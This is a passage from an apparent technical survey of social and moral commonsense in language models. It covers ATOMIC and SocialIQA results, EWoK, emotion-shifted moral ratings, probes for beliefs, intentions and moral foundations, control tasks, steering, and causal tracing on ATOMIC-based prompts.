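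The main result was that adding knowledge from ATOMIC raised accuracy by 4.8 points, from 38.1% to 42.9%. This applies only to the questions, about 2% of the data, for which the search found a different, closely matching statement for each of the three answers. With so few questions to train on, the model without added knowledge barely beat guessing. Both percentages fit a test on 42 questions, in which case ATOMIC raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 18.

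With looser searches that covered more questions, adding ATOMIC lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Including ConceptNet statements at test time never improved accuracy. But when Bauer and Bansal checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand, they found that the best ATOMIC search supplied the missing knowledge 66% of the time, compared with 18% for ConceptNet. This is to be expected because SocialIQA's questions were based on ATOMIC.

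They also tested whether the model with ATOMIC statements could tell ATOMIC's relations apart. For each event, it chose between two statements that differed only in the relation, such as "Person wants recognition" and "Person needs recognition", so guessing would score 50%.

| Relations to tell apart | BERT | BERT with ATOMIC statements |
|---|---|---|
| xReact and xWant | 51.7% | 77.4% |
| xReact and xNeed | 49.2% | 74.8% |
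| xReact and xIntent | 52.3% | 73.3% |
| xIntent and xWant | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| xIntent and xNeed | 44.2% | 42.2% |
| xReact and oReact | 74.3% | 69.5% |

The added statements made reactions much easier to identify, but didn't help the model separate what someone intended from what they wanted afterwards or needed beforehand. Grammar may explain much of this difference. ATOMIC's reactions are mostly adjectives such as "angry", which fit after "feels" but not after "wants". Its intents, wants and needs often share the same grammatical form.

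A separate test supports this explanation. When BERT filled in a blank without extra training, it distinguished wants from reactions 94% of the time, but wants from intents only 57%. High accuracy on a reaction label may therefore require little understanding of feelings.

### Changing one detail at a time

A better-controlled test would keep the answers the same and change only the situation. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built 4,374 items this way, covering 11 areas from spatial relations to social concepts such as helping and hindering. Each item has two contexts (C₁ and C₂) and two target sentences (T₁ and T₂), and each target fits only one of the contexts:

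- C₁: Ali pays salary to Chao. C₂: Chao pays salary to Ali.
- T₁: Ali is Chao's boss. T₂: Chao is Ali's boss.

A model gets half a point for each of these conditions that its probabilities meet:

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂)

P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Here P(T₁ | C₁) is the probability the model gives to the first target after the first context. Each comparison uses the same target in two contexts, so it doesn't matter if the model generally gives one target a higher probability than the other. A model that ignored the context, as BERT-large had to when it was given only SocialIQA's answers, could do no better than chance. In this example, the two contexts also contain exactly the same words, so an association between "salary" and "boss" doesn't help either.

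Some items are less strict. In one, a person is polite or rude to someone else, and the targets are that the first person is respecting or insulting the second. A model could solve this by associating "polite" with "respecting" and "rude" with "insulting".

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best scored 0.80 overall, compared with 0.95 for people. The models averaged 0.86 on social interactions, the easiest area, where the best score was 0.95. They averaged 0.62 on spatial relations, the hardest. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so basic social concepts were already among the things fairly small models handled best.

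Replacing names and objects with others shouldn't matter, but it changed some models' accuracy by as much as 0.07. The way of asking mattered even more. When Ivanova and colleagues compared probabilities, MPT-7B did about as well as the much larger Llama 3 70B. When they instead asked for plausibility ratings from 1 to 5, MPT-7B often gave the same number whatever the item, and it scored 2% if ties count as errors.

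MPT-7B's probabilities show that it had knowledge its ratings barely reflected. EWoK also suits experiments on hidden states, as Ivanova and colleagues suggest, because the two versions of an item differ only slightly.

### Moral judgments that shift with a stated emotion

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) describes a similar experiment on moral judgments using Social Chemistry 101. Saim and Jiang took 4,678 situations from its r/amitheasshole posts, choosing those on which the dataset's workers expected people to disagree. They used GPT-5.1 to write two versions of each situation, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, a narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other.

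Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. Four people also rated 100 of the situations. The table shows how far the average rating moved from that of the original.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
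| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The two smallest models judged the narrator more favorably when the narrator was in a good mood than in a bad one. Mood seems to be a surface cue here, since it doesn't change what the narrator did to anyone else. In a separate set of claims about what people deserve, negative emotions led Llama 3.1 8B to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in 20% of cases, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

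But a shift can be reasonable. Remorse, though a negative emotion, generally raised acceptability, and relief sometimes lowered it. A person might well react the same way, because remorse suggests the narrator recognizes the harm, and relief may suggest they had expected to be caught. A label of only "bad" or "OK" can't show whether the model considered such reasons.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts, but four raters are too few to establish this. One rater did show the typical pattern, and the effect of negative emotions ranged from −0.26 for that rater to +0.85 for another. People's positive shift was also larger than GPT-5.1's. The contrast with people is therefore convincing for the smallest models but not for the strongest ones.

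### Predicting how others will react

Models can be asked to judge an act (a first-order question) or to predict how people will respond to the person who did it (a second-order question). Rai and colleagues put second-order questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, and compared the answers with the human responses in *NormReact*.

The models expected more punishment than people did. They predicted gossip and verbal confrontation especially often, and the open models overestimated gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do, the models tended to switch from gossip to confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint. However, the three commercial models and GPT-OSS did move toward "do nothing" when the observers were strangers.

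Models also predicted less shame and guilt in observers than people did. For family or close friends who learn what someone did, these feelings made up about 19% of the reactions that people predicted, but only 4% to 11% of those that models predicted. Models predicted that observers would feel angry or contemptuous, but seldom that they would feel implicated themselves.

Models with similar overall scores can make very different mistakes. When predicting strangers' emotional reactions, Claude identified 73% of the reactions that people expected, and 80% of its predictions were right. Llama 4 Scout identified 96% of the expected reactions, but only 69% of its predictions were right. Their combined scores were about equal, although Claude missed more of the expected reactions and Llama more often predicted reactions that people didn't expect.

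Rai and colleagues infer that current models don't understand that a person's right to step in depends on their relationship to the rule-breaker. The models' answers don't prove this. All six models had gone through post-training, which may reward clear condemnation, and they list this as a possible explanation for the answers. A model could represent that a stranger is more likely to walk on and still write that the stranger would object.

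The human labels are also predictions, not records of behavior. People often overestimate how readily others enforce norms, so real strangers may step in even less often than the raters expected. In that case, the models' predictions would be further from real behavior than from the labels.

### Social knowledge outside the test

Most ordinary requests don't specify which inference a model should make, as test questions do. If Tracey asks a model to write Aubrey a message about next week's hours, she won't ask how Aubrey will feel about it. A model that answers every SocialIQA question correctly may still write the message without taking Aubrey's feelings into account.

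Some evidence suggests that social knowledge carries over from one test to another. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large on SocialIQA and then on COPA, a test about causes and effects. Its best score on COPA was 83.4%, compared with 80.8% without SocialIQA. Replacing SocialIQA with a dataset of similar size about other everyday situations gave only 76.2%, so the gain probably came from SocialIQA's content and not just from extra training. But COPA is also a multiple-choice test, which is very different from writing a message.

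A model can also write well but score poorly on tests of social commonsense. GPT-3 wrote short stories that readers could hardly tell from human ones, yet it got more than four in ten SocialIQA questions wrong. Replies can also understate what a model encodes. The sender's intent in Kwon's messages about birdhouses could be decoded from the hidden states of models whose replies often ignored it.

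Researchers could get closer to ordinary use by having a model write Tracey's message twice, once after a summer in which Aubrey did her a favor and once after a summer of paid work. If the first message were warmer, the model would have responded to a relevant difference. But the text wouldn't show whether the model had represented Aubrey's feelings or only learned that thanks usually follow the word "favor".

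## Probes: decoding intentions, mental states and norms from hidden states

ATOMIC lists likely motives for thousands of events, so it looks well suited to training a probe for intentions, but no published study appears to have trained a probe on its labels or SocialIQA's. *Social Commonsense Reasoning with Multi-Head Knowledge Attention* (2020) shows how much weight a model gives to knowledge from each ATOMIC relation, but the model receives that knowledge as input. Other researchers have probed for beliefs, goals and moral concerns using labels from other sources. Their results are easier to judge after considering how to build an ATOMIC probe and what could go wrong with it.

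### Building an intent probe from ATOMIC

To test whether a model's hidden states distinguish acts that people do for others from acts they do for themselves, a researcher would give the model only the event. If the input also included ATOMIC's motives, the probe could get the answer directly from the text.

The researcher first sorts the xIntent answers into the two classes. "Wanted to be helpful", the motive for making someone's coffee, clearly belongs in the first class, and "to make money" in the second. "To be nice" is harder to classify, because people are often nice in order to be liked. Some events also have answers of both kinds. The researcher can drop those events, which leaves only the easy cases, or keep them and have the probe predict the share of answers in each class.

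These decisions impose the researcher's categories on the data. Another researcher might sort the same answers into planned and impulsive motives, or friendly and hostile ones, and train a probe that works just as well. Two people can sort the answers independently to check that the rules are clear, but their agreement wouldn't show that the model divides motives the same way.

The next step is to replace the placeholders with ordinary names, so that "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" becomes "Alex makes Jordan's coffee". Each name should appear equally often in both classes, or the probe may learn to associate names with classes, such as "Alex" with helpfulness. Blanks also need fillers, and ATOMIC 2020's isFilledBy relation supplies some, such as "a burglar" for "X catches ___ in the act", though catching a burglar suggests a different motive from catching a spouse.

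The researcher then has to choose which token's hidden state to use. The last token, here the period, is the safest choice because only its hidden state can reflect the whole event. Another option is to extend the sentence. *Social Commonsense Reasoning with Multi-Head Knowledge Attention* phrases xIntent as "because PersonX wanted", and after "because Alex wanted" the model has to predict a motive. A probe would probably do better there, but it would show what the model works out when the text calls for a motive, rather than what it has already worked out by the period without that cue.

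The researcher trains one probe per layer, picks the probe that scores best on the development events, and scores it once on the test events. If the test score were used to pick the layer, a layer could be chosen because it scored well by chance.

The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the probability the probe gives to "for someone else". The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ then turns the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 2 gives p = 0.88.

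Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of this penalty:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for acts done for others and 0 for the rest. If p is 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 when y is 1 and 2.13 when y is 0, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The trained weights w also form a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can compare the directions of different probes, or use one to steer the model.

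Similar events should not be divided between the training and test data. Sap and colleagues' split already keeps together events that start with the same two content words, but it could still separate "PersonX brews PersonY's coffee" from "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". Grouping events by meaning before splitting them would reduce this problem. Versions of an event that differ only in people's names also have to stay together.

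Each SocialIQA question belongs to one of ATOMIC's nine relations, so the relation can serve as a probe label without any grouping. But the wording of a question such as "What will Alex want to do next?" shows which relation it belongs to, and the context alone doesn't determine the relation. A probe for this label would therefore reveal little about social inference.

### What the checks rule out

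A high score on new events is only the beginning. Each check in the table removes one cheap explanation for it.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What could still explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new events | The probe memorized particular events | Similar wording in the training and test events |
| Use the same names in both classes | It linked certain names to certain motives | Anything else in the sentence |
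| Compare with a classifier that only counts words | Vocabulary alone is enough | Combinations of words that usually go with a motive |
| Shuffle the labels and retrain many times | The score is luck | Any real pattern, however superficial |
| Give each verb a random class and retrain | The probe mostly memorizes a class for each verb | Patterns that involve several words |

The word-counting classifier would probably do well on ATOMIC, because verbs such as "helps" and "steals" are strong clues to motive. The probe would then have to beat a high baseline, and even a clear margin might come from slightly better information about word meanings. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing pairs in which the same final sentence follows different contexts, as Kwon did. These pairs would need new labels, because ATOMIC's workers saw only the event.

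The last check in the table is a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps to predict such tags, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as the difference between its two scores:

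selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A larger probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe could have memorized most of what it needed, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions that low selectivity leaves it unclear what the probe has used.

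For ATOMIC, the researcher could assign one random class to all events with "makes", another to all events with "gives", and so on. If each event got its own random class instead, no probe could predict the labels for new events, so the result would only show how high a score luck can produce. In Kwon's experiment with 120 messages, the best score with shuffled labels was between 0.56 and 0.61 depending on the layer, although guessing should give 0.50.

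*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. Another problem is that the score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on a control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights.

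Hewitt and Liang also found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer. Low selectivity is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't prove that a probe's success is spurious.

Even a perfect probe would score below 100% on noisy labels, so researchers should compare a probe's score with how well people agree on the same classes.

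### What a character believes

ATOMIC has no relation for false beliefs, but researchers have probed beliefs more thoroughly than any other mental state. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories from the BigToM dataset. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model reads the story followed by a statement about the pitcher. One probe predicts whether the statement is true according to Noor, and another predicts whether it is true according to an all-knowing observer.

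| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Noor: true; observer: true | Noor: false; observer: true |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | Noor: false; observer: false | Noor: true; observer: false |

This design is much harder to solve with surface cues than ATOMIC's events would be. For Noor's belief, neither the statement nor what Noor saw predicts the label on its own, because each goes with "true" half the time. A linear probe can't combine two separate clues like this, so the model must already have partly combined them. The observer's label is simpler, since it depends only on whether the statement matches the pitcher's latest state.

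Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's label accurately. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. For some of these heads, a single probe could also predict both labels at once.

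Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's own belief, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes from the results that models separate self from other. The labels don't establish this, because the observer's label records what is true in the story, and a model can track that without having any belief of its own about the milk.

They also used the probes' directions for steering. Without steering, Mistral answered 33% of false-belief questions correctly. Adding the direction for "the character believes this" left the score about the same, at 30%. Adding a direction from the joint probe, for "the character believes this and it is false", raised the score to 66% but lowered accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. So a direction that predicts a label well may still have little effect on the model's answers.

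Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, repeated the probing on the same kind of stories with twelve models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, using each layer's full hidden state. Even on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, probes reached 95% on the observer's label. The character's belief was much harder to decode, with probes reaching about 80% on Llama-2-13B and 60% on the similarly sized Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text.

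Fine-tuning models as chat assistants raised the probes' accuracy in decoding the character's belief by up to 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and by less for larger models. This may be because following instructions requires a model to keep track of what someone else wants or knows. Or chat training might only make models better at judging a statement that follows a story. These probes can't distinguish between the two explanations.

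Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompts without changing the correct answers. Adding ten random tokens lowered accuracy on the character's belief, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story also generally lowered accuracy, although it should have helped. Stating the character's initial belief was the only change that raised accuracy. Accuracy on the observer's label stayed at around 95% or higher throughout. An ATOMIC probe would need similar tests, because a direction that works for only one phrasing is a poor representation of motive.

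To check for memorization, they compressed the hidden states before training, which left the probe far fewer weights to memorize with. Most of the accuracy remained when they kept less than a tenth of the numbers, so they found no strong evidence of memorization. This check doesn't show whether the remaining pattern concerns belief or something correlated with it in BigToM.

Belief probes also work on models that process video, not just written stories. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes probes trained on scenes in a simple grid world and then on a more realistic dataset. The labels still come from situations designed so that each belief has a definite answer.

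### Whose intention?

An intention is harder to label than a belief about milk, and studies differ in whose intentions they probe for. In Kwon's messages, the intention is the user's wish for recognition or criticism. The probe's perfect score came from layer 24 of the small Qwen model, and at layer 6 its accuracy was only 74%. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the intent, the probe was already perfect at layer 6. The gradual rise in accuracy when the wording didn't reveal the intent suggests that the model computes it over many layers instead of copying it from the words.

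Kwon also tested intents that the sender only implied. Someone who calls the birdhouse "a birthday present for my mom" probably wants appreciation, while someone who says "it's going in my portfolio" probably wants scrutiny. Probes decoded these intents with 87% to 95% accuracy across six models, compared with 65% for a classifier that counted words. This test is closer to ATOMIC's task because the motive is unstated.

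But a birthday present is also a warmer topic than a portfolio. To separate intent from warmth, Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It reached 83% on the small Qwen model but only 63% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, where guessing would give 50%. The Llama probe's direction therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of message. An ATOMIC probe would face the same problem, since helpful acts tend to be pleasant.

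*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) examines the intentions of people in conversation. The researchers decoded a model's hidden states with a second copy of the model rather than a linear probe. The first copy read a negotiation or an attempt at persuasion, and they inserted its hidden states into the second, which then answered questions about each speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. On the negotiations, accuracy for intentions never exceeded about 21%. On the persuasion dialogues, the second copy could usually identify the intention of the person being persuaded (about 86% to 91% with states from the early layers), but it identified the persuader's only about 40% of the time.

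Hidden states from the earliest layers generally worked best, and Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly encode such mental states there. A simpler explanation is that early hidden states contain much the same information as the words, so the second copy can recover the dialogue from them and use its own layers to infer what the speakers want. It is a far more powerful probe than the one that memorized random tags in Hewitt and Liang's work. Bortoletto and colleagues' linear probes, which can't do much inference of their own, performed particularly poorly in the early layers.

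Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own intentions in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model lists of two to four tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and looked for a sign of the next task before the model began it. They identified 122 attention heads whose outputs carry information about the next task. They read this information by adding up the heads' outputs at one token and inserting the sum into another run of the model, which then described the task in plain English.

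At the end of the previous line of code, the description matched what the model did next about 60% of the time. At the indentation, three tokens before the task began, it matched over 90% of the time. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so these figures are somewhat high. When Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the same information into a program written in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same task there with different code. The heads' outputs therefore reflect the task and not just the next few tokens.

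If the probe in this study predicts a palindrome check, researchers can read the code to see whether one follows. ATOMIC doesn't allow this kind of test. But writing the next piece of code from a list is a very simple intention, and the model has no reason to hide it or mislead anyone.

### Ethical frameworks and Social Chemistry's situations

Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used Social Chemistry 101 with probes in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, but took only the situations from the dataset. They drew 1,200 scenarios from three datasets, 400 of them from Social Chemistry, and had models reason about each in four steps. For each step, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including one that judges acts by their consequences and one that judges them by what they show about a person's character.

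The probe predicted this division of points. Huang and colleagues replaced σ with a function that gives five probabilities adding up to 1, and used KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, to measure how far the predicted shares were from the actual ones. Their baseline predicted the average shares for each step.

| Model | Best layer | KL divergence of the probe | KL divergence of the baseline |
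|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 of 81 | 0.123 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 81 | 0.137 | 0.165 |

The improvement is real but fairly small. It is also spread across layers, with 26 of Llama's coming within 0.005 of the best. Training failed at 23 of Qwen's later layers, so the results there aren't evidence about Qwen. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of a step the model has just written, so it may partly pick up words such as "duty" or "consequences", and beating the average doesn't rule this out.

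The labels are also less certain than they look. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's points with those of human annotators using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same proportions, and found an average of 0.859. But an even split of 20 points per framework would have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a split of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5. Since the leading framework often gets only about 35 points, the reported agreement is weak evidence that people and the scoring model identify the same frameworks in a text.

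The study therefore doesn't show whether the models encode Social Chemistry's own judgments. When asked to grade the situations on the dataset's five-point scale, the three main models matched its labels only 50% to 57% of the time. A probe for those grades would be easy to train on the same scenarios, and might be more or less accurate than the models' answers.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

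Social Chemistry's annotators also marked which moral foundations each rule involves. Two 2026 studies probe for these foundations, again using labels other than Social Chemistry's. The larger study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Yu and colleagues started from a published set of short scenarios, each about one foundation, and used a language model to expand it to about 200 per foundation. They made a similar set about breaches of social convention that aren't moral wrongs. For each foundation and layer, they took the average hidden state for its scenarios and subtracted the average for a comparison set:

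v = (average of h for the foundation) − (average of h for the comparison)

This gives a direction without fitting a probe. They scored each new text by measuring how far its hidden state points along v. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, a demanding test because real posts differ a lot from neat scenarios.

In all seven models without post-training, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher on the matching direction than comparison posts did. In the weakest cases, though, a randomly chosen post about the foundation would outscore a comparison post only slightly more than 55% of the time, so some of these directions would make poor detectors. Yu and colleagues report each result at the layer with the largest separation, which makes the figures better than they would be at an average layer.

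Post-training strengthened the care direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the sanctity direction in Mistral-7B, but weakened all five directions in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A probe trained on one version of a model may therefore need retraining for the next.

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which look for structure in hidden states without being told what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

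h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, and f is how strongly it is active. On any given text, f is zero for most features, so each feature tends to stand for something fairly specific. Nobody labels the features during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means.

For each foundation, Yu and colleagues picked the features whose directions were most similar to v. They searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most strongly, had GPT-5.1 summarize what these had in common, and had people check the summaries. In one Llama model, the features for care included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. This distinction is finer than any in Moral Foundations Theory's categories or Social Chemistry's labels.

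Steering with either kind of direction changed the models' answers. Yu and colleagues added v to the hidden states while models filled in a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, agreement with that foundation's items rose steadily as they added more of v, and fell when they subtracted it. They also steered four models with the ten best-matching features together, which had a stronger effect than v in 17 of 20 cases.

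Steering also changed answers to a question about political ideology, in line with the known link between conservatism and valuing loyalty, authority and sanctity, so these directions influence more than moral vocabulary. But all this evidence comes from questionnaires, and a model that agrees more strongly that loyalty matters might not act differently when someone asks it to betray a confidence.

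Yu and colleagues see their results as support for theories in which morality has several separate dimensions, against the view that it reduces to harm. The experiment doesn't settle this, because they began with five sets of scenarios and computed a direction for each, so they were bound to get five directions. The directions do identify the right Reddit posts, which shows that the five categories correspond to differences in the hidden states, but some other number of categories might fit just as well or better.

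### Six directions and a missing pattern

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) directly examines how the moral foundations relate to one another inside a model. The study uses six foundations, the five in Social Chemistry plus liberty/oppression. For each foundation, a language model wrote 40 sentence pairs, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one matched in length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each foundation on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight.

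Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so it could have fitted almost any labels on the training data. The test sets were also tiny, and Reblitz-Richardson points out that even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

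The paper's main evidence comes from the angles between the six directions, measured by their cosines. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. If all six were nearly identical, the model would have only a general "this is moral" signal, while if they were at right angles, the foundations would have nothing in common. The table compares their average cosine in one middle layer with those of other sets of six.

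| Six directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment, each with its own neutral sentences | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own neutral sentences | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts that all share one set of neutral sentences | 0.53 |

A cosine of 0.26 is an angle of about 75 degrees, so the foundations are mostly separate but overlap somewhat. The first row shows that unrelated concepts don't produce this overlap by themselves. The last row shows how easily an experiment's design can create overlap. If all six moral probes had used the same neutral sentences, part of their similarity would have come from those sentences.

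The foundations may share a signal for anything upsetting or admirable, rather than one for morality. Moral sentences are usually more emotional than neutral ones, and only one of the six comparison concepts, sentiment, comes close to testing for this. Reblitz-Richardson names the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral concepts, but didn't run it.

Moral Foundations Theory also divides the six foundations into two trios. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together, so directions should be more similar within each trio than between them. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this in any layer. Care paired most consistently with sanctity, which is in the other trio, though both involve protecting something vulnerable.

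The statistical test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20, though. There are only ten ways to divide six things into two groups of three, so even if the theory's division had fitted best, the chance of this happening by luck would have been 1 in 10. The lack of a significant result therefore means very little. But the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten, which is mild evidence against the prediction, at least for this model and these sentences.

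The same study looked at dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. The direction for each type of dilemma overlapped with the directions for its two foundations 2.7 times as much as with those for unrelated foundations, but the two together accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma direction. The directions for care and authority therefore aren't enough to find conflicts between them. This matters for Social Chemistry because many of its situations are conflicts and its rules often involve several foundations.

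### When the probe works but the human scheme doesn't fit

The six probes can all succeed even when their directions don't follow the theory's grouping. Each probe tests only whether some direction separates one set of examples from another, so the probes for care and loyalty can both succeed however the two are related. A probe would probably also succeed on categories that no psychologist has proposed, such as wrongs that happen at work and wrongs that happen at home.

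The theory may describe something different from what the model represents. Psychologists support the two trios partly with surveys, in which people's answers correlate with each other and with their politics. A language model learns from text by many people, so it may place care near sanctity because people write about them in similar ways, even if different people value each. In that case neither the theory nor the model is wrong, and a mismatch is not evidence that the model misunderstands morality.

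The measured structure also depends on the method. When Reblitz-Richardson calculated the directions by subtracting averages, as Yu and colleagues did, the average cosine was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes' weights. A claim that a model "organizes" moral concepts a certain way should hold under both calculations, and ideally with sentences from another source. Social Chemistry's rules would be a good test because people wrote them and other people labeled their moral foundations.

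If a researcher only wants to sort ordinary events by motive, and the probe does so accurately on new ones, it matters little whether the model has a category for "acts done for others". The mismatch does cause problems, however, with unusual events. Suppose the model mainly distinguishes friendly acts from hostile ones. In most ATOMIC events, friendly acts are also done for others, so the probe would score well. But it would fail when PersonX praises a manager's report to get an expense claim through, because the act is friendly but self-interested.

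To detect this failure, the researcher needs events that the two schemes would label differently, such as selfish flattery and a painful but well-meant warning, rather than more events of the same kind. The probe's label is probably about right if it sorts these events by motive. If it sorts them by friendliness instead, the researcher has still learned something about the model, but should rename the probe.

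## Interventions: testing where social knowledge sits and whether the model uses it

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so researchers also intervene on the model's hidden states. Two studies have done this with descriptions of everyday events, and their results seem to conflict. One used ATOMIC and found commonsense knowledge spread over much of the model, while the other used people's accounts of their own emotions and traced the model's answers to a few middle layers.

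### Causal tracing

Both studies draw on research into encyclopedic facts. For Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the question was which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
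2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens of "Space Needle". The model loses track of which landmark it is, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state holds much of what the model needs to answer.

Two differences in the probability of the correct answer summarize the result:

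damage = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

recovery = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies causal tracing to a newer type of model, divides the recovered probability by the probability lost to noise. This ratio is 47% for Meng and colleagues' averages.

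Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the named thing, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the position where the model produces its answer.

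This map depends partly on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping one name for another, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The MLP peak was two to five times higher with noise, and hardly stood out with swapped names. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, but they don't dismiss the noise results. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

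Causal tracing also doesn't show where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that researchers can overwrite a fact by changing weights in layers other than those tracing identifies. The tracing results did not indicate which MLP layer would be best to edit.

### Tracing ATOMIC's events

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) adapts causal tracing to ATOMIC. It introduces a benchmark, CKEBench, which turns triples from all 23 relations of ATOMIC 2020 into 15,600 prompts with target answers. For example, the prompt "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to" has the target "live happily ever after". Some of the relations are physical, such as what an object is made of, so the results cover more than social knowledge.

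The paper's main text gives 3,224 prompts for xAttr, the largest relation, but an appendix gives 19,441, which is more than the whole benchmark contains. The appendix may count triples before filtering.

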